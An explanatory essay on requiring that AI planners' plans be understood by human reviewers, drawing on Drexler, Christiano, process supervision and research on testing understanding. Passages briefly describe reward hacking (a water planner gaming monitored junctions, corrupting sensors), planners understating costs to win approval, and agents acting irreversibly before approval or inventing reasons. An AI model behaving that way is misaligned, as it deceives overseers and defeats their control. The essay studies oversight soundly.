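# Restricting AI systems to plans humans can understand, and what the restriction costs

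## What is the proposal to carry out only plans that people understand?

The comprehension requirement is a proposed rule for using AI systems that plan better than people do. It allows an organisation to carry out an AI's plan only if the people who review the plan understand it. The AI system that produces the plans is called the planner, and it is superhuman if its plans are better than those of the best human experts. The reviewer is the person or team that must understand and approve a plan before anyone acts on it. The rule is meant to guard against a superhuman planner, which could produce a plan that is harmful in ways nobody can see. But it would also block an excellent plan if nobody could see why it was good.

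Suppose a city asks a planner how to secure its water supply for the next thirty years. The four-hundred-page plan replaces the oldest mains, moves a pumping station, keeps the upper reservoir half empty every spring, and resets several hundred valves each hour. The city's engineers can follow the changes to the mains and the pumping station, and they agree with them after redoing the hydraulic calculations. They cannot work out why the reservoir should be half empty, because the planner's explanation rests on interactions among rainfall, sediment and demand that nobody on the staff can check. The valve schedule is not even legible, meaning that a competent reviewer could not follow it in the time available. In simulation, the whole plan does much better than the engineers' own.

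Under the comprehension requirement, the city leaves out the reservoir rule and the valve schedule. This may spare it a shortage in the first dry year, or it may remove the best part of the plan and leave the rest hardly worth doing. The engineers cannot tell which, because those parts make this an opaque plan, meaning one whose reviewers cannot follow why it would work, even with explanation. The capability cost is the value lost when the best available plan is not among those the reviewers understand. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described the same choice in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, using the example of an AI's inscrutable design for a particle accelerator. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it, in which case they are "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your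 AI could do".

### The document, the reasoning and the training

The rule could apply to the plan document alone. The engineers would then have to understand what the contractors and control systems are going to do, and why it should work. Even this is harder than it sounds, because a clear document can still leave out what matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level command. Similarly, every engineer understands a line such as "adjust the valves as measurements come in", but it leaves all the later decisions to the planner.

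A stricter version requires people to understand the reasoning that produced the plan as well. Language models often work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. An engineer who reads it might learn that the planner chose the half-empty reservoir to make room for floodwater, or for a reason missing from the official explanation. But the text may not contain everything that shaped the plan. How someone reaches an idea can also differ from why it works. Mathematicians sometimes guess a theorem and find the proof years later, and their colleagues check the proof.

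The rule could also apply to the planner's training, to guard against reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training through behaviour the designers did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists reward hacking among five research problems about accidents, and as one of those that arise when designers specify the wrong objective. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator. If developers trained the water planner in a simulator and scored it on pressure at the monitored junctions, it could learn to keep the pressure up at those junctions and let it drop everywhere else. Its plans would score well and look reasonable to a reader. To prevent this, developers could reward only steps that a person can judge.

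The proposal requires people to understand the plan and the reasons it should work. Access to the AI's reasoning and control over its training make it more likely that the stated reasons are the real ones. No version of the proposal requires engineers to trace each calculation inside the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise does not require this for human oversight in general, as long as other safeguards keep consequential activity within limits that people can assess.

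### Who proposes, who chooses and who acts

A rule about approving plans requires someone to review each plan before it is carried out. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, described a way to arrange this in *The Open Agency Model*. When a single agent both plans and acts, its plans stay inside it and may effectively be secret. An open agency separates these jobs. Generative models produce several competing plans on request, and other systems criticise and compare them. In the version in Drexler's *Role Architectures*, people then choose a plan, with AI systems to evaluate and explain the options. Task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within set budgets and deadlines, while monitors report results and the plan goes back for revision. For a city's water supply, three systems might each propose a plan, and a fourth might search for droughts in which each plan would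 fail. Engineers would then choose a plan, and agents would change the valve settings one district at a time.

The roles are separate, but the same very capable model could fill all of them, as long as the planner produces a plan that other systems can act on. This lets Drexler allow the models that draft and test proposals to exchange messages no human can read. He considers natural language too poor a medium for design work, even among human engineers. The proposals themselves, however, need clear explanations that survive scrutiny, and Drexler adds in a footnote that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". When there are several plans to choose from, rejecting one may sacrifice very little, provided that a well-explained alternative is nearly as good.

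The footnote is the closest Drexler comes to a comprehension requirement, but it is much weaker. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he remarks that no single person understands everything about a large project, and yet spacecraft reach the Moon. Somebody does usually understand each part of a spacecraft, however, which is not true of the city's reservoir. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) even allows a decision maker who is short of time to scan a menu of presumably excellent options and "make a quick, gut choice". Readers of the open agency post raised the same issue. One asked who would oversee every machine in a nanotechnological treatment for ageing, and another answered that AI systems would have to check the instructions because humans could not. An open agency can therefore run with reviewers who understand rather little, whereas the comprehension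 requirement adds the condition that people understand a plan when they choose it.

That condition helps only if the explanations are meant to inform. Drexler's argument about this is easier to follow with some notation. Let *V* be the value of the outcome if the city adopts the plan, *V*₀ the value if it does not, and *p* the probability that it adopts. Developers who optimise a planner for results in the world are maximising *pV* + (1 − *p*)*V*₀. Whenever *V* is greater than *V*₀, the planner can raise that score by raising *p*, for instance by understating the costs. If developers optimise for *V* alone, persuading the city to adopt the plan does not raise the score. Drexler concedes that competition may favour seductive advisers anyway. The remedy is also harder to apply in training than to describe, because developers who measure *V* by asking people how good a plan looks are again rewarding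 persuasion.

### Earlier proposals: approval and process

Before language models existed, researchers already wanted plans that people could work with. Austin Tate, a planning researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote that black-box planning systems were unacceptable in many situations. He wanted hierarchical plans that people and software could share and edit together.

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014) brought the idea into the discussion of superhuman AI. Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give after considering the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur pursues no other goal. If Hugh is careless, Arthur will be careless too. Christiano thinks this is a milder failure than an agent with a wrong goal, which would have a motive to hide the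 mistake.

Christiano acknowledges that this limits Arthur. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how good the decisions can be. In chess, Arthur would play moves that Hugh thinks are good, even though Hugh wants moves that are actually good. Most of Christiano's essay is about raising this limit. Hugh's deliberation is hypothetical, so he can spend far longer on a decision than any real supervisor could. He can also have computers, assistants and hindsight. When he can't judge the final move, he can rate small internal steps, such as which lines of play to explore. An earlier version of Arthur can also help him oversee a later one.

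Approval in this sense does not guarantee comprehension. Christiano notes that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent trying to maximise approval could seek those actions out. He suggests, among other things, approving only those changes in Arthur's thinking that someone can make Hugh understand, which is nearly the comprehension requirement applied to reasoning. But he also welcomes the prospect that a system of many approved parts would make decisions too subtle for Hugh to follow, which the comprehension requirement would block.

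Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made a related case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published by Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit. Developers of an outcome-based system optimise the whole system for its final results. A process-based system breaks the task into steps that humans understand, and people supervise those steps. Astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had ever deployed one, because its modules and deployment plan were well understood. A process for reviewing medical studies might check whether each paper's patients resemble the reader and whether the study was a randomised trial, discard the papers that fail, and summarise the rest. A person can check every step without already knowing the right answer.

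Ought gives two reasons to supervise a system's process rather than its outcomes. First, long-range forecasting and policy have hardly any outcome data to train on, and the city will not know for thirty years how its plan turned out. Second, systems can game outcome measures. If corrupting a sensor is an easier way to get a high score than supplying the water, a capable enough optimiser will eventually corrupt the sensor. But Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that in vision and language, systems trained end to end replaced those with human-designed structure and did much better. They also concede that a developer can almost always improve any single metric by starting from a sensible decomposition and then optimising the whole, after which the parts no longer mean what they did. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has objected for similar reasons that process supervision gives up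 too much capability. MONA, a later training method, is meant to keep an overseer's judgement of each step without giving up long-range planning.

The term "process-based supervision" has since narrowed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it to mean rewarding correct reasoning steps as well as final answers. A planner could get every step right and still produce a plan too long for anyone to understand as a whole.

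### Understanding, trust and results

Much of what now passes for human oversight doesn't require people to understand what they approve. If a person only has to approve or reject, they can do so without understanding anything. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, calls this kind of procedure "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement". His everyday example is a coding agent that asks its user to allow a command when the user can't realistically assess the consequences in the time available. Lumbroso objects to approving work when nobody could recover the reasons behind it even if they tried, but he accepts quick approvals in general, since a one-word yes can follow real deliberation.

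Approval of that kind rests on trust, because the engineers accept the half-empty reservoir only on the word of the planner, its vendor, or a second AI system. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, approval is more than a formality only if the reviewer has good enough evidence to judge by, time to weigh it, and the authority and practical means to stop or change what happens. Lumbroso writes that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task", so training also makes this trust less reliable.

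Approval based on results relies on a track record or a pilot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) tends to favour this approach. Because people cannot approve every action in a long chain, it places human decisions at defined points according to risk and reversibility, and lets approval requirements relax for agents that have proved reliable. Under a comprehension requirement, the track record would not count. A planner with fifty successful plans would have to explain the next one just as a new planner would. This is a severe rule that discards real evidence. The defence is that a track record is evidence about cases similar to past ones, and a city adopts very few thirty-year water plans.

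An engineer who understands the reservoir rule can explain why the reservoir should stand half empty and what would have to be different for the rule to be a mistake. Lumbroso makes the second part his criterion for AI agents. For every consequential choice, an agent should state what would have made it choose differently, in a form that a third party can test. If a coding agent reports that it kept the newer of two conflicting versions of a file because the older one still referred to a component that no longer exists, a colleague can check the older file and may discover that the agent invented the reason.

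Real cases will often fall in between. Lumbroso describes commissioning a mobile application from several AI systems, though he knew nothing about the programming language or the architecture. He could test whether each function did what he wanted. He could also read and challenge the reasons for the technical choices, but only someone else could have verified them. This is one practitioner's account of his own project, with no comparison case, but his position was roughly that of the water engineers. A strict reading of the rule would have stopped the project unless a programmer joined the review.

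### What is in dispute

People disagree most about how much capability the restriction sacrifices. Under Christiano's cap, the loss is everything the planner can see and the reviewer cannot, though he was cautiously optimistic that a well-equipped overseer could keep up. Drexler holds that human oversight adds value in design work, since finding out what people want is part of the task. His argument is persuasive for deciding how much risk of shortage the residents will accept, but less persuasive for questions about sediment, which don't depend on what people want.

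The rule is also hard to enforce. Reviewers under pressure can approve plans they have not understood, and a planner with direct control of equipment, such as valves, can act before anyone approves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a request for approval as "notification rather than control" if the agent has already done something irreversible by the time it asks.

Another difficulty is competition from rivals who do not adopt the rule. Christiano said in an interview that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, but then guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without competition, because people want nicer things soon. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* sets out the argument that once AI systems make better strategic decisions than people, those that don't have to wait for human decisions will have an economic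 or political advantage. Drexler replies that speed matters in missile defence and high-frequency trading but much less in strategy, where a system that can make excellent decisions could as easily offer people excellent options to choose from. This answers the worry about delay, but it does not show that people could require themselves to understand plans and still remain competitive, because a person can choose one of those options without understanding it.

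## What does it mean to understand a plan?

A person who claims to understand a plan may mean they could repeat it, or that they could fix it if something went wrong. Anyone who writes a comprehension requirement has to decide how much understanding to demand. Suppose a regional health department has enough influenza vaccine for two-fifths of its population and asks an AI planner how to use the doses. The staff expect people over 65 to come first, because influenza kills them most often, but the plan starts with schoolchildren, moves on to care-home staff, and reaches the over-65s in the sixth week. It also holds back a tenth of the doses until January.

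### From repeating a plan to repairing it

At a minimum, a reviewer who understands a plan can restate its steps. A clinic manager who has read a vaccination plan and can say which group gets the vaccine in which week knows enough to book halls and nurses, but may still have no idea why the children come first.

Another official knows the planner's reasons. Children spread a great deal of influenza, and the vaccine works less well in older people, so the planner expects to protect grandparents best by vaccinating their grandchildren. But the official may have only memorised this explanation. The philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is so means having control over the reasons. Kenneth Boyd's *Group Understanding* lists the abilities she has in mind, which include following someone else's explanation, putting it in one's own words, drawing the right conclusion from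 the reasons, and doing the same in a similar but not identical case. An official who has memorised the explanation can follow it and perhaps rephrase it, but may not be able to draw the right conclusion when the case changes.

A reviewer who can predict the plan's effects knows more than the reason for each step. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, has proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*). This standard carries over well to plans. An epidemiologist who meets it expects fewer school absences in November and fewer hospital admissions among older people some weeks later. They also see that older people will have less protection than usual in October. An official who knows only the reason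 for each step could easily miss the October gap, because it comes from the order of the steps.

People can still make good predictions from long experience of ordinary winters, but they need to understand more to say what would happen if conditions changed. Suppose the vaccine prevents illness but doesn't stop people from passing the virus on. Vaccinating children would then do little for their grandparents, and the over-65s should probably go first after all. Someone who had only learned what usually happens would still expect admissions to fall. According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), nobody can answer questions of this kind from an explanation of one decision alone. A person who knows nothing about the structure and chemistry of the atmosphere cannot say how global warming would differ under other conditions, and an official who knows nothing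 about how influenza spreads likewise cannot say how the results of the vaccine plan would change.

The most demanding ability is repairing a plan when it fails. In the second week a freezer fails and ruins half the remaining doses. The epidemiologist can see that the original schedule will no longer work, but may not know whether to release the January reserve, finish the primary schools, or switch to the over-65s immediately. To choose, someone has to make several new plans and compare them, which is the job the department gave to the planner.

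The order of these abilities is not strict. A clinic manager with twenty years' experience might reschedule around a broken freezer without knowing any epidemiology. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also ranks the questions differently, putting "why" above "what if" because why-questions take counterfactual reasoning, in which people mentally undo what happened and simulate an alternative. To work out unaided why the children come first, a person has to imagine a schedule in which they don't and follow it through. A reviewer who gets the reason from the planner can skip that work, so being able to state the reason is weak evidence of understanding.

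### The feeling of understanding, and the truth of the reasons

All five levels are abilities, and a reviewer can wrongly feel sure of having them. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel, who did much to clarify what a scientific explanation is, thought understanding was only a psychological by-product of science and of no interest to philosophers. If understanding were just a feeling, it would make a poor safety rule. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people looked at visualisations of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with or without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the AI, but these ratings don't measure whether anyone could do more afterwards. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, had already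 set a stricter requirement, that what a machine learns should make people better at the task.

De Regt's answer to Hempel is that understanding is a skill. De Regt (2015) describes it as the ability to use a theory to predict what a system will do, where the theory must be intelligible but need not be true. It is reasonable not to require truth, because epidemiologists learn a lot from models in which everyone of the same age mixes evenly with everyone else, although no real town is like that.

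Leaving out truth is risky for a safety rule, however. The review of de Regt's book objects that a just-so story could be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the data. A planner trained to win approval would be good at producing such stories. Suppose the planner put schools first because school clinics report their figures quickly and its developers scored it on reported vaccinations. An official could still learn the story about grandparents, use it fluently, and predict the first month correctly. Boyd's minimal account of understanding excludes this case because it includes a condition of getting it right, and a comprehension requirement needs the same condition. A simplified model of how people mix can meet that condition, as long as the reasons in the model are the ones that make the plan work.

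### Epistemic opacity

The doses held back until January are a harder case. Suppose the planner chose this step by simulating every household in the region over thousands of possible winters. The simulated results are best when the department holds back a tenth of the doses, but nobody on the staff can see why a tenth is better than a fifth or none.

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know everything in it that bears on whether to accept the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) argues that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.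 Simulations of many interacting agents often produce patterns that nobody could have found without running the program. The reserve looks like one of these patterns.

Yet the same simulation also produced the advice to start with schoolchildren, which the staff can understand. They can sketch on a single page how infection passes from school to home. An opaque process can therefore produce a plan that people understand. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction between understanding a phenomenon and understanding how an AI generated its output. It cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that people can come to understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of the computation. The staff don't understand the reserve because they have only the simulation's output.

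A step that people can't understand now may make sense later. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a time, and notes that if mathematicians found an exact solution for a model that now needs simulation, the opacity would disappear. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, likewise hold that whether a theory is intelligible depends on context and can change. For example, an epidemiologist might notice next year that the reserve helps only in winters with two waves of infection, and the step would then make sense.

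### Can a team understand what no member understands?

No single person in the department is an expert on immunology, school timetables and cold storage. Perhaps the department as a whole understands the plan, but it is unclear what that would mean.

Counting how many members of a group understand a plan can give odd results. The case for vaccinating children first depends on two claims, that children spread most of the influenza and that the vaccine stops them from spreading it. One reviewer accepts only the first claim, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts both. Each claim has a two-to-one majority, but only one reviewer accepts the whole argument. The department therefore approves the plan if it votes on each claim separately and rejects the plan if it votes on the argument as a whole. Boyd adapts this paradox from work on group belief. He also describes two historians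 who each understand part of why Rome fell. One blames invasions and the other corruption, and both causes were real. Because neither accepts the other's explanation, the pair cannot give a consistent account.

Boyd thinks a group can understand something that none of its members fully understands, if they rely on one another to reach that understanding. He compares two car-repair shops with equally skilled specialists. In one, the mechanics trust each other's work and share what they find. In the other, they distrust one another and keep rechecking each other's work. If a combination of brake and alignment problems makes a car noisy, both shops may get rid of the noise, but only the cooperative shop can explain what caused it.

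The comparison only partly applies to safety, because rechecking a colleague's work slows down a repair shop but is much of the purpose of a review. The noise is the more useful part of the example because it arises where two specialities meet. In the vaccine plan, the immunologist knows that protection takes about two weeks to develop, and the schools officer knows that parents return consent forms late. Unless someone puts these facts together, nobody will notice that many children will still be unprotected when infections start to rise. A review team therefore needs people who understand how the parts affect one another, as well as a specialist for each part.

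*Understanding-First AI Engineering* defines a group as having collective understanding if its members have complementary knowledge, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine their disagreements, and can maintain all this as people leave and evidence changes. The members don't have to agree, and no one person has to understand everything. The engineers behind a Moon mission, Drexler's example of a project too large for one mind, could meet this definition. The health department could not meet it for the January reserve, because its staff have no relevant expertise to combine. Humphreys similarly distinguishes work that scientists divide among themselves from computation that is inaccessible to all of them.

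### Does understanding count if it came from the AI?

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that when people rely on a human expert they cannot check, somebody in the community still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI's output, the community lacks that understanding. By this argument, the department would not fill the gap by counting the planner as a member of the team. The argument rests partly on the view that science exists for human ends, which not everyone will share. The paper's other reason applies more directly to plans. As long as nobody can confirm an AI system's reliability and aims without relying on AI, people need their own checks, and the planner's assurance about its own reserve does not provide one.

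It is different when the staff learn something from the planner that they can then use without it. We don't think less of a doctor's understanding because it came from a textbook. But the source does affect how carefully the staff should check what they learn. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) points out that we usually take a human expert's explanation as evidence that the expert grasps the causes. Language models produce equally fluent explanations with the right vocabulary, whether or not they have a similar grasp of the causes.

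How people use the explanations also seems to matter. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants understood the result at the end of seven working sessions, and in all seven they had asked questions or guided the AI critically. One participant gave the AI one step at a time because a lot of code at once was too hard to go through. These sessions were on average only 23% complete, and five of the seven participants were experts. Seven sessions are very few, and the researchers measured understanding as short-term recall, which is close to being able to restate the steps. The higher levels would presumably take longer to reach.

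### The formal version: expected plans and explanations

In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019) make one part of this precise for automated planning. A planner and a person can have different models of the same task, where a model consists of a starting situation, a goal, and the available actions with their costs and effects. The planner's model is *M*ₚ and the person's is *M*ₕ. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of a plan π in a model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A plan is explicable to the person if it works in *M*ₚ and its cost in *M*ₕ is close to *C*\*(*M*ₕ). That is, a plan makes sense to someone if, given what they believe, it is about as good as any they could think of.

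When the best plan in *M*ₚ looks wrong in *M*ₕ, the planner has two options. It can choose a plan closer to the one the person expects and accept a higher cost. Or it can keep its own plan and give an explanation *E*, a set of corrections to the person's model, after which the person's model also shows the plan to be the best. Chakraborti and colleagues' algorithm combines the two options. Among plans that work in *M*ₚ and are optimal in the corrected model *M*ₕ + *E*, it minimises

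|*E*| + α · |*C*(π, *M*ₚ) − *C*\*(*M*ₚ)|

where |*E*| is the number of corrections and α is a number the designer chooses. The second term contains only the extra cost, above that of the planner's best plan. A high α makes extra cost expensive, so the planner explains more. With α at zero, the planner minimises explanation alone.

In the vaccine example, plans are compared by the number of hospital admissions they lead to. The department's staff believe that the vaccine protects only the person who receives it, that children play little part in spreading influenza, and that the vaccine works well in older people. The planner's model differs on all three points. If the planner corrects none of these beliefs, the staff will think it best to start with the over-65s, which would lead to 800 admissions according to the planner's model. If the planner tells them only that vaccinated people rarely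 pass the virus on, they will see the case for starting with care-home staff, which would lead to 600. They need all three corrections before starting with schoolchildren looks best to them, and that plan would lead to 500.

| Who comes first | Admissions (hundreds) | Corrections | Score, α = 0.2 | Score, α = 1 | Score, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-65s | 8 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 9 |
| Care-home staff | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
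| Schoolchildren | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The planner chooses the plan with the lowest score, so it starts with the over-65s if α is below 0.5, with care-home staff if it is between 0.5 and 2, and with schoolchildren if it is above 2. If the staff had time to absorb only one correction, they would have to settle for starting with care-home staff, which would lead to 100 more admissions than starting with schoolchildren.

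Chakraborti and colleagues applied the method to a robot searching a damaged building for a human commander with an outdated map. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the map. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that the commander would have expected needed none, but their average cost was 16, nearly three times that of the best plans. These averages come from different numbers of problems (124, 25 and 40), so the ratio is only a rough guide. The researchers also asked 27 people to judge whether the robot's routes were optimal, and let them request an explanation for a small penalty. People requested one almost a third of the time even when the route was optimal on their own map. When it was not optimal, they did not ask in about 20 to 25% of cases.

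Those mistakes point to a gap in the theory. The method assumes that the person can compute as well as the planner, so that once they have the same facts, they will see that the plan is best. In chess, both players know all the rules and can see the whole board, so there is nothing to correct and |*E*| is zero, but a beginner still cannot see why a grandmaster's move is good. A superhuman planner's advantage may often come from better computation rather than more facts, and then a list of corrected facts would not make its plans understandable.

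Another drawback of searching for the shortest explanation is that the algorithm stops correcting people's beliefs once the chosen plan looks best to them. Staff who approved the care-home plan after one correction would still wrongly believe that the vaccine works well in older people. They could explain why care-home staff come first, but would be wrong about what to do if the homes were already well protected. Explicability in this sense therefore guarantees little more than that a person can see a reason for the plan.

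### How much the requirement should demand

Under a sensible comprehension requirement, reviewers must be able to say what would happen if conditions changed, at least for the choices that decide whether the plan helps or harms. They can get the steps and the reasons from the planner's own explanation, and they can often predict the effects from experience while conditions stay normal. But none of this would reveal that the plan fails if the vaccine doesn't stop transmission. Lumbroso wants an AI agent to state what would have changed its choice. The standard described here also requires reviewers to be able to work that out themselves, without rerunning the planner's simulation for every question.

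Understanding a plan should not usually require the ability to repair it. People can have good grounds to reject a plan without being able to design a better one, and if they could rebuild the whole plan themselves, they would have little need for a superhuman planner. They do need to be able to repair a step that cannot wait for a new plan. For example, if a freezer fails and the vaccine in it will spoil by evening, someone on site has to know what to do with the vaccine.

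A rule that people must "fully understand" a plan would be stricter still. Taken literally, it means that nothing relevant may be opaque to them, and Humphreys' argument implies that no plan based on a large simulation could pass. The department's old plans would fail too, since no official knows everything about how a vaccine produces immunity. Even complete information might not help. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of data in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. People have to leave out most of that detail to understand the water.

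What they can leave out depends on their job. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025), which extends de Regt's account from science to technology, argues that different types of technological understanding go with different sets of what-if questions. The department could therefore write down the questions that matter before it reviews the plan. What happens if the vaccine does not stop transmission, if deliveries come three weeks late, if many parents refuse, or if the main strain mostly infects older people? Reviewers who can answer these questions and give true reasons understand enough to approve starting with schoolchildren, even if they cannot reproduce the forecast of 500 admissions. To approve the January reserve, they would also have to say in what kind of winter holding back doses would be a mistake. Until somebody can, the department would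 have to give out those doses in the autumn.

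## How can a reviewer's understanding be tested?

A health department could easily ask its reviewers whether they understand the vaccine plan, but their answers would be weak evidence because people tend to overrate their understanding of how things work.

### Why a reviewer's own report is weak evidence

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) called this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overrated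 their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes, and later researchers found the illusion in experts as well as novices. Reviewers are therefore probably better judges of whether they know the order of the vaccine schedule than of whether they know why it works.

The department could ask reviewers to explain a plan in writing and then rate their own understanding, but someone would have to mark the explanation. A lower rating doesn't show that the reviewer has found a gap in their understanding of the plan, because it may reflect a general loss of confidence. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) found that trying to explain one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand quite different things. After trying to explain how a zip works, people reported knowing less about how snow forms.

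Ready access to an AI system may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues found that people who had read an AI system's explanations felt they understood it, but then did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, self-rated understanding rose by an average of 0.35 points on a five-point scale across 128 people, and it rose most among those with the least experience of such material. They may have had the most to learn or been the easiest to reassure, and ratings alone can't show which.

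### Predictions and what-if questions

A better test is to ask people for predictions. In forward simulation, a person sees a new case, usually with an explanation, and predicts what the AI system will decide. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people such a test. Each participant saw a jagged curve with one stretch highlighted, supposedly the part on which an AI had based its decision, and predicted whether the AI would put the curve in class A or class B. A peak in the relevant stretch meant A and a valley meant B, but participants had to work this out themselves. There was no real AI, and the researchers had created the curves and the classes, so they knew the correct explanation and could misplace the highlighting by an exact amount. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then made 20 predictions without it.

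With correct highlighting, participants got 69% of their predictions right on average, where guessing would give 50%. When only 70% of the highlighting fell in the right place, the average dropped to 54%. Some people did very well with correct highlighting while others did no better than chance, so a department should score each reviewer separately rather than rely on the average. Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations and their own understanding. These ratings tracked accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, so they were uninformative when some of it was wrong, which is when a reviewer would most need a warning.

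Counterfactual simulation comes closer to the standard that reviewers should be able to say what would happen if conditions changed. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version in which a person sees a case, the AI's output and its explanation, then predicts the output for an altered case. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people have to find an alteration that changes the AI's decision. For the vaccine plan, an examiner could ask whether starting with schoolchildren would still be best if the vaccine did not stop transmission, or ask the reviewer to name a change that would make it better to start with the over-65s. A reviewer who guesses will get about half of the yes-or-no questions right but will rarely name a correct change. However, an expert has to mark the answers to the open question.

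Researchers designed these tests to measure whether people can predict an AI system, but a plan's reviewers need to predict what will happen in the world. If a planner wrongly assumes that most grandparents see their grandchildren every week, a reviewer who shares the planner's assumptions could predict all its recommendations and make the same mistake. Testers should therefore ask reviewers to predict outcomes, such as hospital admissions, rather than the planner's recommendations.

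### Explaining it back

Doctors face a similar problem with consent, because a patient can sign a form without understanding it. Some use a method called teach-back, in which they ask the patient to describe in their own words what will happen and what could go wrong. They then explain again whatever the patient misunderstood and repeat the question.

Many people who consent to a clinical trial have misunderstood something important about it. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) combined the results of 103 studies. About three-quarters of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time. Only about half understood randomisation, the use of chance to decide which treatment they received, and 55% could name at least one risk. These figures had not improved in thirty years. Trial participants are often ill and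 rarely have medical training, so professional reviewers should do better. But all these people had agreed to take part, so approval is poor evidence of understanding, even when the law requires the person to be informed.

Asking officials to explain a plan back can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for. An official might wrongly say that children are vaccinated first because influenza is most dangerous to them, and still answer most yes-or-no questions about the schedule correctly. An examiner can catch officials who have only memorised the planner's explanation by asking them to explain a changed plan, such as one for a region with very few children.

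It is safer to test both predictions and explanations, because the two do not always agree. Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI used, and only 14 of the 51 who had seen correct highlighting could name it. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern. An examiner who relied on predictions alone would pass these people, although the comprehension requirement calls for true reasons. Reviewers who know the subject well but struggle to put it into words could fail a test based only on explanations.

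### Using the knowledge without the machine

In 1988, Donald Michie set out three criteria for systems that learn from data. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. The strictest, the ultra-strong criterion, requires the system to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better at the task than people who studied the same data on their own.

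*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first test of a system against the ultra-strong criterion, thirty years after the criterion was proposed. It defined a rule's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can apply the rule to new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The participants were 43 cognitive-science students in Germany who knew some logic programming. They saw facts about an invented branch of chemistry and examples of a relation between substances, which was the relation between a grandparent and a grandchild in disguise.

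Of the 22 students who tried to work out the rule from the examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7. The researchers then showed them the rule found by Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, and their average rose to 5.24. A second group of 21 students saw Metagol's rule without first trying to find it and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. People could therefore use a rule that almost none of them could have discovered. Superhuman plans can pass the comprehension requirement only if this is possible. Other researchers have since given chess grandmasters a similar before-and-after test on ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program.

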